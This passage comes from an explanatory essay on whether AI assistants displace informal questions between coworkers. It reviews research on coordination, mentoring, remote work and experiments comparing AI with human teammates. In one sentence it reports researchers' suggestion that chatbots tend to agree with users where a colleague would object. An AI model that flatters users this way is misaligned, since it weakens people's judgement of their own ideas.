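Averages may also hide what happens to junior staff. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked records of ChatGPT's business accounts to workers' roles and found especially intense use among people early in their careers. These workers also have the most small questions. If newcomers ask colleagues less while senior staff spend more time reviewing AI output with each other, the average across 12,000 workers could rise even though newcomers have fewer conversations. In the Clutch survey, 76% worried that newer employees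 were missing out on learning from colleagues, and a third had noticed less mentoring. However, 76% had asked an AI a work question they were too embarrassed to ask a person, and some of those questions would never have reached a colleague anyway.

The results may change as more people on each team use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative American survey to show that workers in almost every kind of job use generative AI, but that in most occupations fewer than half do. The situation in Dillon and colleagues' trial, where a user worked mostly among non-users, is therefore less outdated than the age of the software suggests. Once all six people in the release team have an assistant, the payments developer could get fewer routine questions from her five colleagues, but she could also get AI-written code to check from all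 of them. The current figures don't show which change would be larger.

### A trial that counts consultations

An experiment now under way should measure the questions directly. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026), registered in June 2026, sets out a plan to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The work was due to run from July to the end of November, and the project was due to finish in February 2027. Because the researchers registered the plan beforehand, readers can check whether the published results are the ones they planned to look for.

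The researchers plan to have 110 people work alone and 220 work in pairs, with half of each group randomly assigned to get AI. Everyone will do a real piece of work on a platform the researchers built. They will be able to consult a supervisor who has firm-specific information, and the platform will log every message to a partner or the supervisor and every use of AI.

The logs will show how often people consult each other, when, and about what. The researchers will record whether a worker consults a partner before or after drafting their own part. If people with AI ask as many questions as those without, but only after finishing their draft, a simple count would show no difference, even though partners would have lost the chance to influence the draft while it was still easy to change. The researchers will also sort the exchanges into routine and non-routine work, and into types such as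 help-seeking, coaching and criticism. If only routine exchanges disappear, that would support the view that AI frees colleagues for better conversations, whereas a fall in coaching and joint problem-solving would be much more worrying.

The supervisor makes it possible to test for the mistake about failed cards. Expert raters, who won't know which workers had AI, will judge how well the finished work uses the firm's own information. If people with AI consult the supervisor less and their work fits the firm worse, they have probably accepted sensible general answers where they needed ones specific to the firm. If their work fits just as well despite fewer consultations, the questions they didn't ask would have helped little, at least for this task.

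The researchers also vary how the pairs earn their bonus, paying some according to the experts' ratings and others according to their partner's evaluation of them. If AI reduces consultation only in the first group, people would seem to drop contact when they aren't rewarded for it, and employers could address that.

With 55 pairs in each group, the trial can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.40 standard deviations. For example, if workers without AI consulted their partner ten times on average, with a standard deviation of five, the trial would detect a true difference of two consultations about four times out of five. It could easily miss a difference of one. The trial is even less able to detect whether the two kinds of bonus change the effect of AI, because that difference would have to be roughly twice as large, about 0.8 standard deviations.

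Unlike the release team, the freelancers also haven't worked together before and probably won't again. They can't lose touch with people they have only just met, and they have little reason to ask questions just to maintain a relationship. In Rizzo's records, people with AI relied more on colleagues they already knew well, so a trial with strangers may find a larger fall in consultation than an established team would experience.

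## Whether less informal contact harms coordination

If AI leads colleagues to ask each other fewer small questions, the change matters only if teams need those exchanges. People who hold the displacement view assume that teams do need them, while people who think AI frees colleagues assume that teams can do without most of them. Researchers had studied this question for decades before ChatGPT, mostly by comparing people who work near each other with people who work apart.

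According to research cited in *Interaction and Outeraction*, a paper on instant messaging, informal exchanges help people solve problems together, coordinate, form bonds and learn from each other. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others, and an AI with access to a company's records could provide some more easily than others.

### Catching mistakes where people's work meets

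Kraut and Streeter (1991), in *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development*, got usable survey answers from 563 people on 65 projects at a company that built software for the telecommunications industry. Respondents rated how much their project relied on documents, schedules, reviews and unscheduled meetings, how well informed they were, and how well the project fitted in with other groups' work. To measure personal contacts, Kraut and Streeter gave each person a list of 100 randomly chosen supervisors and asked them to circle everyone they had talked to in the past two years.

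Projects whose members knew more people elsewhere in the company were better informed, and better-informed projects were better coordinated. The benefit was largest in uncertain projects, where plans kept changing or the work was unfamiliar. Projects that relied more on documents, delivery schedules and error tracking were no better coordinated, after Kraut and Streeter controlled for the kinds of project that used these methods. A company that uses AI mainly to produce more plans and status reports may therefore gain little. In the published version of the study, *Coordination in Software Development* (1995), Kraut and Streeter criticized most coordination tools for supporting formal procedures and neglecting informal ones.

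The survey is weaker evidence about quick questions within a team, because it counted contacts outside the project. Respondents also judged their own project's coordination, and people on a well-run project may have had more time to get to know others. Respondents thought informal communication was especially valuable when a project was certain, which contradicts the theory that it matters most when a project is uncertain.

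Herbsleb and Grinter studied a software project whose developers worked at several sites. They found that the hardest part was integration, or joining the separately built pieces, and that coordination problems were much worse between sites, largely because informal communication had broken down. But a project like this also spans different time zones, cultures and languages, so it's hard to tell how much of the trouble more informal contact would have prevented.

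Informal contact can also cause mistakes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Communication Should Be Formal* warns that fast, flexible channels sometimes lead to errors that slow organisations down. For example, the app developer and the payments developer might agree at her desk that customers can cancel a retry, and then each assume the other has told the tester.

An AI with access to company records could catch some of these mistakes instead. Begel, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Coordination in large-scale software teams*, surveyed 775 Microsoft engineers and found that they coordinated mostly about schedules and features, not code. Companies usually write these down, so an AI could tell the support writer that a feature has been delayed. It could also read the retry code and the app developer's new screen together and work out that a customer might pay twice, even if nobody had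 thought of it.

But records leave out a lot. Kraut and Streeter point out that people often answer a direct question with much more than the asker requested, but write too little for anonymous readers, as in code comments. Writing things down takes effort, and the benefit goes to someone else. Today's teams write far more in chat than developers did in 1991, so records probably leave out less now. Still, if the app developer asks the AI instead of the payments developer, the payments developer never gets the question that would have prompted her to explain, and the AI has no explanation to find.

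Kraut and Streeter also give a reason not to idealise asking colleagues for help. When they asked people about the last problem they couldn't solve alone, most had turned to someone on their own project, often someone sitting nearby. People chose these colleagues more for their convenience than for their knowledge. An AI is even more convenient, and for many problems it may well give a better answer than a colleague would.

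### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose the release team meets to decide whether to launch on Thursday or wait until Monday. All six know the announcement is ready and a competitor will launch next week. Only the tester knows the app sometimes freezes on old phones, only the payments developer knows the bank has maintenance planned for Friday, and only the support writer knows she will be answering customers alone at the weekend. Each of these three knows two reasons to launch and one to wait, but if they share what they know, they will have three reasons to wait and still only two to launch.

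Psychologists call this a hidden profile, where the best choice becomes clear only when people share what each of them alone knows. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering about 4,800 groups. They distinguished between sharing facts that only one member has and talking openly in general, such as keeping each other up to date. The table shows how each correlated with performance and with cohesion (how strongly a team holds together), adjusted for measurement error. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

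| | Performance | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing facts that only one member has | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Talking openly in general | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Teams are bad at sharing information that only some members have, which is the kind of sharing most closely related to performance. In hidden-profile tasks, they spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had (a correlation of 0.69, where 0 would mean equal time). Teams also shared more when their members were similar, or when more of them could have found the answer alone. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that the teams with the most to gain from sharing information do less of it.

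In the analysis, teams that talked more openly tended to perform better, although Medical Xpress (2009) reported it as showing that "talkier" teams are less effective. The analysis suggests only that general talk helps performance less than talk that brings out something new.

Even this result is less certain than it looks in the table. The studies of unshared facts relied more on groups that researchers had assembled, while the studies of open talk more often used existing teams and self-reports. In the eight studies that measured performance objectively, such as by profit or simulation score, the overall correlation between sharing and performance was only 0.21.

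Teams in the analysis shared more information when their discussion had a structure, such as an instruction to go through all the information before deciding. Sharing unique facts was also more closely related to performance in structured discussions (0.46) than in free ones (0.34). The release team might therefore do better with one meeting in which everyone has to name a risk than with a dozen chats in the corridor, although the analysis doesn't compare informal contact with meetings.

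An AI with access to company records could help prepare that meeting by finding the bank's notice in the payments developer's email and putting it on the agenda. It would miss the freezing phones unless the tester had reported them, and she may not have bothered if she thought the fault was minor.

### Knowing whom to ask

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus) combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what. It found that team cognition was strongly related to how teams work together and perform. A team that loses track of who knows what is therefore likely to work together and perform less well. There is less evidence on how much informal contact a team needs to keep this knowledge up to date.

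The largest study of lost contact examined Microsoft's move to remote work in March 2020. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, Longqi Yang and colleagues analysed the records of about 61,000 of the company's US employees from December 2019 to June 2020. They used difference-in-differences to compare people who had just left the office with people who already worked from home.

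According to *The Future of Information Work*, an article by members of the research team, remote work reduced the number of business groups a person had contact with by 7% and the share of collaboration time they spent with other groups by 26%. The share they spent with weak ties, meaning people they seldom dealt with, fell by 32%. People also made fewer new contacts and dropped fewer old ones.

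These changes are large, but the researchers did not show that the changes harmed anyone's work. They expected people to hear less new information and teams to coordinate less well with each other, but called the evidence that this was already happening "suggestive". They also measured only whom people dealt with, and someone who hasn't talked to a lawyer for three months can still remember that she handles contracts.

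An AI could do part of this job better than people's memories can. In a company of thousands, few people know who last dealt with a particular bank, but an AI that can search old messages and code might name that person in seconds. It helps less with the other half of the exchange, because searching the payments developer's old messages doesn't tell her what the app developer is building.

Companies have tried to use technology to create chance contact, with poor results. Kraut, Fish, Root and Chalfonte (1990) closely observed spontaneous conversations and concluded that sight is important for starting them, because people can see who is there and whether it is a good moment to talk. *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1992) describes an attempt to recreate this with a desktop video system called Cruiser. For four weeks, 23 summer students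 and mentors at a research laboratory could use it to call each other. The system also started calls between people at random, to imitate colleagues passing in a corridor, and ended each call after a few seconds unless somebody chose to continue.

When a user called a particular person over the video link, the two went on to talk 54% of the time. When the system started a call at random, they talked only 3% of the time (about seven of 236 attempts). An AI that has read both people's work might do better, because it could give them a reason to talk. But even the calls people chose to make were mostly for checking on progress or arranging a time to meet. Users reported doing the actual work face to face, partly because they couldn't look at the same document or blackboard over the link, a problem modern software has solved.

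### Teaching junior colleagues

Researchers have long known that people who sit close together work together more. Times Higher Education's *Study confirms physical proximity drives research collaboration* (2017) describes an analysis of more than 40,000 papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which academics in the same workspace were three times as likely to collaborate as those 400 metres apart. But universities tend to seat people from the same field together, and many of them would collaborate anyway.

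Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) avoided this problem in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*. They studied software engineers at a large online retailer whose headquarters had two buildings, a ten-minute walk apart. Some teams sat together in one building, and others were split between the two, often only because no desk was free near the team when someone joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home and this difference disappeared. If sitting together had mattered, engineers on the one-building teams should have lost more from the closure than those on the split teams.

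The researchers measured feedback by counting the comments that engineers wrote on each other's code before it went live. Their data covered 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams got 23.9% more comments on each piece of code. After the closure, most of this difference disappeared. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates had increased feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments. Feedback from colleagues outside the team stayed about the same for both kinds of team, which makes it unlikely that the one-building teams happened to have work that needed more review before the pandemic.

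The lost comments included useful ones. The researchers paid outside engineers to rate a sample, then used the ratings to train a program to classify the rest. Comments classified as helpful or well reasoned fell slightly more than comments overall. About half of the total loss came from the back-and-forth after the first review, when engineers ask what a comment meant or how to act on it.

Junior engineers lost the most feedback. When everyone worked apart, new and young engineers got little more feedback than experienced ones. Women lost 39% of their feedback, compared with 13% for men, partly because women asked fewer people to comment when they couldn't ask in person.

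Emanuel and colleagues used the firm's return to the office to test whether feedback improved the code, because they had no earlier data on quality. Once the firm asked for three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates were all based at headquarters introduced serious bugs 1.4 percentage points less often than those with distant teammates. That is a big improvement, since only about 3.5% of all changes had such bugs. Its size is surprising because on a typical day these engineers were in the office with only 27% of their teammates, compared with 13% on the other teams. The estimate also becomes less precise when the researchers allow for more differences between engineers.

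Other evidence from the same firm makes the result more believable. During the closure, when everyone got similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had earlier sat with their teams still introduced fewer bugs than those who had not. The longer they had sat together, the better their code was. Other firms also hired these engineers away more often, which suggests that they noticed the difference.

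Senior engineers produced less code themselves because of this teaching. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer pieces of code a month than those on split teams. Engineers at the firm typically wrote about two a month for the main product. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home, but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

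These results support both sides of the argument about AI. They show that contact which looks like an interruption can make junior staff better at their jobs for years, but that it also burdens experienced staff, as people who worry about collaborative overload have long said. To judge whether the teaching is worthwhile, a company would need to know how much the juniors improve and how long they stay.

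AI could change this trade-off more than anything else discussed here, because it can explain code at any hour without taking up a senior engineer's time. Emanuel and colleagues expect young engineers to gain most from general advice, such as how to structure code, and new employees to gain most from knowledge of the firm's own tools. A general chatbot can already give general advice, and an AI with access to company records could provide much of the knowledge about the firm's tools. But juniors may not learn anything from an answer that solves their immediate problem. Emanuel and colleagues compared engineers who had learned in different ways once they were working under the same conditions. A fair test of AI would do the same, checking how well juniors judge and correct code after a year of asking an AI instead of a colleague.

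### Building trust

The evidence on trust is the thinnest. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that open talk was moderately related to cohesion, but from only five studies, and people in a close team may talk more because they like each other. *Informal communication in organizations* (2022) still reported that researchers had assumed the importance of informal communication more than they had tested it.

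Informal contact can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. *Electronic Mail and Organizational Communication* (1998) examined an organisation where people communicated less overall as they used email more, and much of what they lost was greetings. AI could have a similar effect when it answers questions that people used to ask colleagues, even though nobody would think of a greeting as a question for a machine. If the app developer no longer walks to the payments developer's desk to ask about failed cards, he also stops asking about her weekend.

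It is harder to show that a team with fewer greetings coordinates worse. One possible link is goodwill among the retailer's engineers. Their firm expected them to review code when asked but did not reward long or thoughtful comments, because people would have padded their reviews to earn the reward. Much of the teaching therefore depended on goodwill. Emanuel and colleagues did not measure the bonds between people who see each other, but they suggest that these bonds help explain why engineers teach at all, especially since the firm loses its investment when a well-taught engineer leaves.

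Giving an AI access to company records does little to build trust between coworkers. The AI can find from old messages that the payments developer is reliable and tell the app developer, who may believe it and build on her answer without checking. But trust also affects whether she will stay late to help him, and his reading about her gives her no reason to do so.

### What carries over from remote work to AI

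The losses at Microsoft and at the retailer are a poor guide to how much harm AI will do, because remote work and AI reduce contact in different ways. A team that goes remote loses all face-to-face contact at once and gains no new source of answers to its questions. People who use AI choose which questions to ask it instead of a colleague, usually get an answer, and can still see each other in person.

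The networks also changed differently. Microsoft's staff had contact with fewer groups after they began working from home, whereas the people who got Copilot in Rizzo's study had contact with more colleagues. The one similarity is that both groups spent a larger share of their collaboration time with colleagues they already knew well.

When one member of a team at the retailer worked in another building, feedback fell even between teammates who still sat together, probably because the whole team moved its daily meeting online so that the distant member could join. This effect probably doesn't apply to AI, because if the designer starts asking a chatbot, the other five have no reason to change how they meet.

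The finding that people are sensitive to small obstacles does carry over. Engineers a ten-minute walk from some of their teammates got no more feedback than engineers whose teams were spread across the country. If such a short walk matters that much, people will probably also respond when one source of help becomes slightly easier to use than another. A private assistant gives people a much easier alternative to asking the payments developer, even though asking her is no harder than before.

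Company records could miss a drop in the questions that people used to ask aloud. The retailer's data also make a large hidden drop less likely, though not a small one. When the engineers lost face-to-face contact, they wrote fewer comments to each other too. If spoken and written contact usually fall together, a large drop in spoken questions should show up in the records as less written contact. AI could break this pattern by giving colleagues more code to review in writing.

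The most useful lesson may be that the benefits appeared before the harm. When the retailer's engineers began working from home, senior staff produced more code within months, while the harm to junior engineers' skills emerged later and was harder to measure. If AI relieves senior staff in the same way, a six-month trial would record the benefit and miss most of the harm.

### A simulation of teams that learn with AI

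To study longer-term effects, Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis built a computer model in *AI-human learning systems* (2025) of how individual knowledge, collective knowledge and an AI's knowledge affect each other over five years. They based the model on earlier work with software engineering teams and did not observe any teams using AI. Anderson's university, the University of Texas at Austin, describes the study in *AI*, an article from its McCombs School of Business.

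With typical settings, AI at first made the simulated teams 12.5 times as productive. After six months their productivity began to fall, and three years later it was only about three times its starting level. It fell because AI helps people concentrate on their own jobs, and they become so specialised that they have trouble talking to others about their work. The team's shared understanding of the project then decays, which also slows individual learning, because that depends on the team's shared knowledge.

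Shared understanding began to decline after only five weeks, long before productivity fell. To see how this delay can arise, suppose the people in the release team learn four useful things about each other's work every week, while three others go out of date. Their shared knowledge grows by one item a week. If AI lets them work more separately and they learn only two, their shared knowledge shrinks by one item a week. A team that starts with 50 items will hardly notice the loss for a month or two, and may still be getting faster because of the AI.

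The simulation shows that an early gain can be followed by a later loss, which matters because most experiments last only a few months. It can't show that real teams will follow this path, because the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how specialisation affects communication, which is the point in dispute. The size of the effects is also hard to take as a forecast, since the gains in the company data on AI are far below the simulated twelvefold gain. Even after their decline, the simulated teams were three times as productive as when they started.

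Real data so far give little support to the proposed cause. If AI made people too specialised to talk to each other, colleagues should have less contact, but contact grew in Rizzo's records, which cover 13 months. It also grew in the three-month experiment at the European technology firm, though that experiment would have ended before problems appeared in the simulated teams. Neither study measured whether people still understood what their colleagues were working on. To test the model, researchers could ask members of real teams every few months to describe each other's current tasks, and check whether their descriptions become less accurate in the teams that have AI.

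## Whether AI can supply what a teammate supplies

If one person with an AI can do the work of a team, a company may lose little when colleagues stop asking each other questions. Two large experiments have compared working with an AI to working with another person, and the AI did well in both. But the tasks took about an hour or less, and the participants mostly didn't know each other.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

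Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble took part in one-day online workshops. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Charles Ayoubi and their colleagues published the results as *The Cybernetic Teammate* in *Organization Science* in June 2026. Participants worked on real problems from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming, and proposed new products, packaging or ways to sell them. The researchers promised to present the best proposals to the heads of the business units.

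The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Those with AI also got an hour of training in using it. Each pair consisted of a commercial specialist and someone from research and development, the usual mix for early product work at the company. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how they had been produced.

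The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. All columns except the last give differences measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. The emotion columns show how participants' feelings changed during the task.

| | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone without AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
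| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 | 9.5% |
| Alone with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. They scored slightly higher, but this could be chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true difference between 0.09 in favour of the pairs and 0.35 in favour of the lone AI users, so any advantage the pairs had was small.

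The main text of the journal article doesn't report time savings, but two of the researchers did elsewhere. Ethan Mollick, in a 2025 newsletter post also called *The Cybernetic Teammate*, wrote that the groups with AI spent 12 to 16% less time on the task. Hila Lifshitz, in Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, wrote that individuals with AI finished 8 to 10 minutes faster than those without it. Together, these figures imply that the task took little more than an hour.

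AI also supplied some of the expertise that people usually get from a colleague. Without AI, commercial specialists working alone mostly proposed commercial ideas, and people from research and development proposed technical ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were clearly commercial or clearly technical, probably because one partner dominated. Pairs with AI produced more balanced proposals.

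The benefit was especially clear for employees who rarely developed products. Pairing two of them without AI hardly improved their proposals (by 0.02 standard deviations), but giving one of them an AI instead of a partner raised quality by 0.32. That is about as much as pairs gained when at least one partner developed products regularly (0.31).

The emotional results are harder to interpret. People who used AI became more enthusiastic, energetic and excited during the task, and less anxious and frustrated. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can provide some of the emotional benefits of teamwork. But participants had signed up to learn about AI, so those who got to try it had a good reason to be pleased, unrelated to companionship. The researchers also warn that these were immediate reactions, and that less friction between people can reduce useful disagreement.

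Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the research, and several of the paper's authors work for the company. Mollick writes that Procter & Gamble had no control over the results.

### What a second person added

Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce exceptional proposals. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, more than two and a half times the share for people working alone without AI. This is the experiment's best evidence for keeping a human colleague, but it is not strong. The pairs' lead over people working alone with AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and their lead over pairs without AI was even less certain (p = 0.19).

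People without AI also seemed better at judging their own ideas. Everyone wrote down five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with 37% for the groups with AI and 20% for someone choosing at random. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots tend to agree with people, whereas a colleague objects. The groups with AI still developed better ideas, because their initial five were better.

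Dell'Acqua and colleagues also roughly estimated how much of the AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone but by only about 0.15 for pairs. If AI had helped only in ways that a second person doesn't, pairs should have gained as much as individuals. The researchers therefore attribute about 40% of the individual gain (0.15 of 0.37) to help that pairs could also use, and the other 60% to the AI doing what a partner would otherwise have done.

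The paper calls this split indicative, and it could be far off. The gain for pairs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and good proposals may simply be harder to improve than mediocre ones.

It is also unclear how much the person contributed. In many of the proposals made with AI, more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI, and the experiment did not test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combines results from 420 papers, found that people working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people without it. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If the same was true at Procter & Gamble, the AI drafted very well and the employees working without a teammate may have added little.

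Pairs don't automatically benefit from sharing an AI either. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, found that pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using AI together produced far fewer and worse documents than people who used it as they liked.

### What an hour with a stranger can show

Two people with different jobs who meet on a video call can pool what they know and catch each other's mistakes. The Procter & Gamble experiment is a fair test of whether an AI can do the same, and it is realistic for work that companies give to people brought together for a single project.

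But the partners had no time to develop most of what a lasting team relies on. They knew little about each other beyond their job titles, so they had hardly any transactive memory and couldn't anticipate each other's needs. They also had to get used to each other, which takes up a larger share of an hour's work than of a year's. The 0.24 that a partner added may therefore understate a familiar colleague's value. It could also overstate it, since people who have worked together for years sometimes stop questioning each other.

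The experiment's results probably understate what AI can do for other reasons too, since the models were old and the participants had little practice with them. A similar experiment today might well find that one person with AI does clearly better than a pair without it. Mollick makes this point too, but adds that results could differ for larger teams or longer projects.

An earlier experiment suggests that team size matters. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) compared 122 teams of three to five people, some with AI and some without, with 139 people who each worked alone with GPT-4. Participants wrote career advice for students and a digital strategy for a chain of shops. The lone AI users finished much faster, but on average even the teams without AI did better. Lone users who spent as long as the teams did as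 well as teams without AI, but not as well as teams with it. However, participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may also have been more diligent.

A single session can also give the wrong impression of how a team will get on with an AI. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, had 17 teams of students work with an AI team member in short weekly chats over five weeks. In some teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in others it drew in quieter members. Teams whose AI drew in quieter members at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher. The size of this change is uncertain because the study had few teams and measured collaboration with only three questions. It also had no teams without AI, so it can't show whether either version was better than none.

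### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

The other large experiment recorded how people worked together as well as what they produced. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recruited 2,234 people in the United States through an online research platform and randomly paired each with another person or with an AI built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The AI could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only a person could submit an advertisement.

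The pairs produced 11,024 advertisements. People working with AI each made 50% more than people working with another person, which works out from the published figures to about 5.8 advertisements compared with 3.9. A human pair therefore made nearly eight, about a third more than one person with an AI. An employer paying by the hour would prefer the AI, but one who needs the most advertisements by the end of the day would prefer two people.

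Ju and Aral describe the AI as a partial substitute for another person, but nobody in their study worked alone, so they can't tell how much the AI contributed. Two people have to agree on every headline, and each might have made more advertisements alone. Some of the 50% difference could therefore come from two people slowing each other down rather than from the AI helping.

A separate group of people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text from people working with AI scored 0.33 points higher than text from human pairs, but their pictures scored 0.13 points lower. The pairs' text was more varied. At Procter & Gamble, proposals made with AI were also more alike than those made without it, which would matter to a team that relies on its members having different ideas.

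Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. The ads made with AI performed about as well as those made by human pairs. Better text slightly raised the share of people who clicked, and better pictures slightly lowered the cost of each click, so the two groups' strengths roughly offset each other.

### How the conversations changed

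People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. Ju and Aral describe this as a shift towards delegation. A typical message to the AI was a request for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, whereas human partners apologised for going to get coffee or argued about whether blue or green would look better.

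Ju and Aral report 25% more messages about the task and 18% fewer social and emotional ones, but these percentages refer to each kind's share of a person's messages. People with AI sent so many more messages in total that the number of social and emotional messages probably rose by about a third, while the number about the task roughly doubled. People apparently still chatted with the AI, but a larger part of the conversation was instructions.

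Social messages also seem to have been useful between people. In human pairs, people who devoted a larger share of their messages to socializing made more advertisements, while people who did so with an AI partner made fewer and worse ones. These are only correlations, and people who get on well may both chat more and work faster. Still, the result suggests that friendly remarks between colleagues are not wasted time, even in a 40-minute task with a stranger.

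Each participant had only one partner, so the experiment can't show how an AI affects the way teammates treat each other.

### Producing work and keeping it aligned

In both experiments, the job ended when people submitted their work. Nobody had to build the new product or check that it matched what another team had promised customers. The advertisements didn't depend on each other either. When a pair submitted one, the screen cleared and they could start the next.

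The release team's work is different because its parts have to stay consistent with each other over time. An AI can write an excellent help page about failed cards without doing the coordination needed to keep the page matched to the payments code and the app's screens next month. Neither experiment measured whether people's work stayed aligned over months. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a one-day workshop doesn't capture "extended coordination challenges and iterative rework cycles", and Ju and Aral leave long-term collaboration to future research.

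In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) use the term "coordination continuity" for how well people and AI agents keep a workable basis for interdependent tasks as the work changes. They argue that access to the same documents isn't enough to maintain it, because a document can stay the same while its meaning for the team changes.

Suppose the release plan says the app will retry a failed card after three days. After the tester reports the double charge, the team decides in a Wednesday call to launch without retries, but nobody updates the plan. An AI asked to write the help page could follow the plan and describe a feature that customers won't get. The support writer would avoid this mistake because she was on the call. An AI with access to a transcript might avoid it too, if it recognised that the decision overrode the plan.

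The colleague's advantage is easiest to see here, but it depends on what the AI can access and how well it uses it, and both are improving. Lindley and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, developed their ideas from two small team studies and their own experience working with AI agents, and they haven't yet tested these ideas.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a Microsoft pilot in which three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce a paper with whatever AI tools they liked. The teams could generate material much faster than they could assess it together. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but recorded what the team decided to do with the result in only six cases, though they may have missed some decisions. One team stopped using AI when it designed its experiment. Afterwards, no team asked for a stronger model, but all three wanted to do the stages one after another instead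 of in parallel. One participant wrote, "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." The time limit may have caused much of the trouble, and the pilot had no teams without AI for comparison.

Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can be good at a task but bad at coordinating it. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of AI coding agents more than 600 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents could message each other as they worked, and the researchers then merged their code and tested it, as Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* explains. The success rate was about 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts, so the agents had the programming ability but lost some of its benefit by working together. These results date from January 2026, and newer agents may coordinate better. The study also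 paired agents only with each other, so it provides little evidence about how well they coordinate with people.

### Whether smaller teams would need less coordination

Dell'Acqua and colleagues draw the fairly bold conclusion that AI can act as a teammate for some kinds of work, and that companies may need to reconsider the size and makeup of their teams. Ju and Aral similarly suggest that AI could let a firm produce more without hiring proportionally more people.

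The strongest objection is that both experiments tested the part of teamwork that AI does best. An employee with AI can produce a proposal as good as a pair's, but companies also need teams to notice when one person's decision affects somebody else's work. A manager who replaces half a team because AI can produce its documents may not notice what the team has lost until parts of the work turn out to be incompatible.

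Defenders of the researchers' view can reasonably reply that AI may not need to coordinate people if it lets fewer people do the work. A team of six has 15 pairs of people who might need to keep each other informed, while a team of three has only three pairs. If the app developer could write the payments code with AI, nobody would have to tell him about the retry when he designed the message for failed cards, because he would have decided on it himself.

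This would be a gain, and for some products it may be the main one. But it works only if one person can take responsibility for both parts. If the app developer still needs the payments developer to check the AI's code, the two still have to coordinate, as the designers and engineers did at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied. Employees in the European experiment gained connections, which also suggests that AI had not made their colleagues unnecessary.

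## Whether an AI team member disturbs the people in the team

A company can also keep all its people and add an AI to the team. Even if the AI does its own part well, it may make the others' work harder. For example, they may not be able to predict what it will do next, or they may have to find each other's messages among its own. Researchers have mostly looked for such effects in laboratories, often with students who worked together for less than an hour. Few of the experiments used anything like the agents that working teams now have in their chats, such as Google's Team Agent. These experiments are better at showing how an AI can disturb a team than how often it does.

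### Losing the ability to anticipate each other

Much of a team's coordination is implicit. In the release team, the app developer fixes the layout for old phones first because he knows the tester will start there. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, tested what happens to this kind of anticipation when a machine takes a colleague's place. (Dell'Acqua also led the Procter & Gamble experiment.)

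*Super Mario Meets AI* used a video game in which players have one minute to fetch the ingredients for a recipe. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the experiment. Participants first played four rounds alone so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then formed 110 teams of two and had two teams at a time play on the same screen as a small "firm". Partners had to work together, and all four players had to avoid running into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in computer player replaced one person in some teams while other teams stayed the same, and everyone played six more rounds. The researchers also brought in new human players at random, according to an earlier abstract of the paper.

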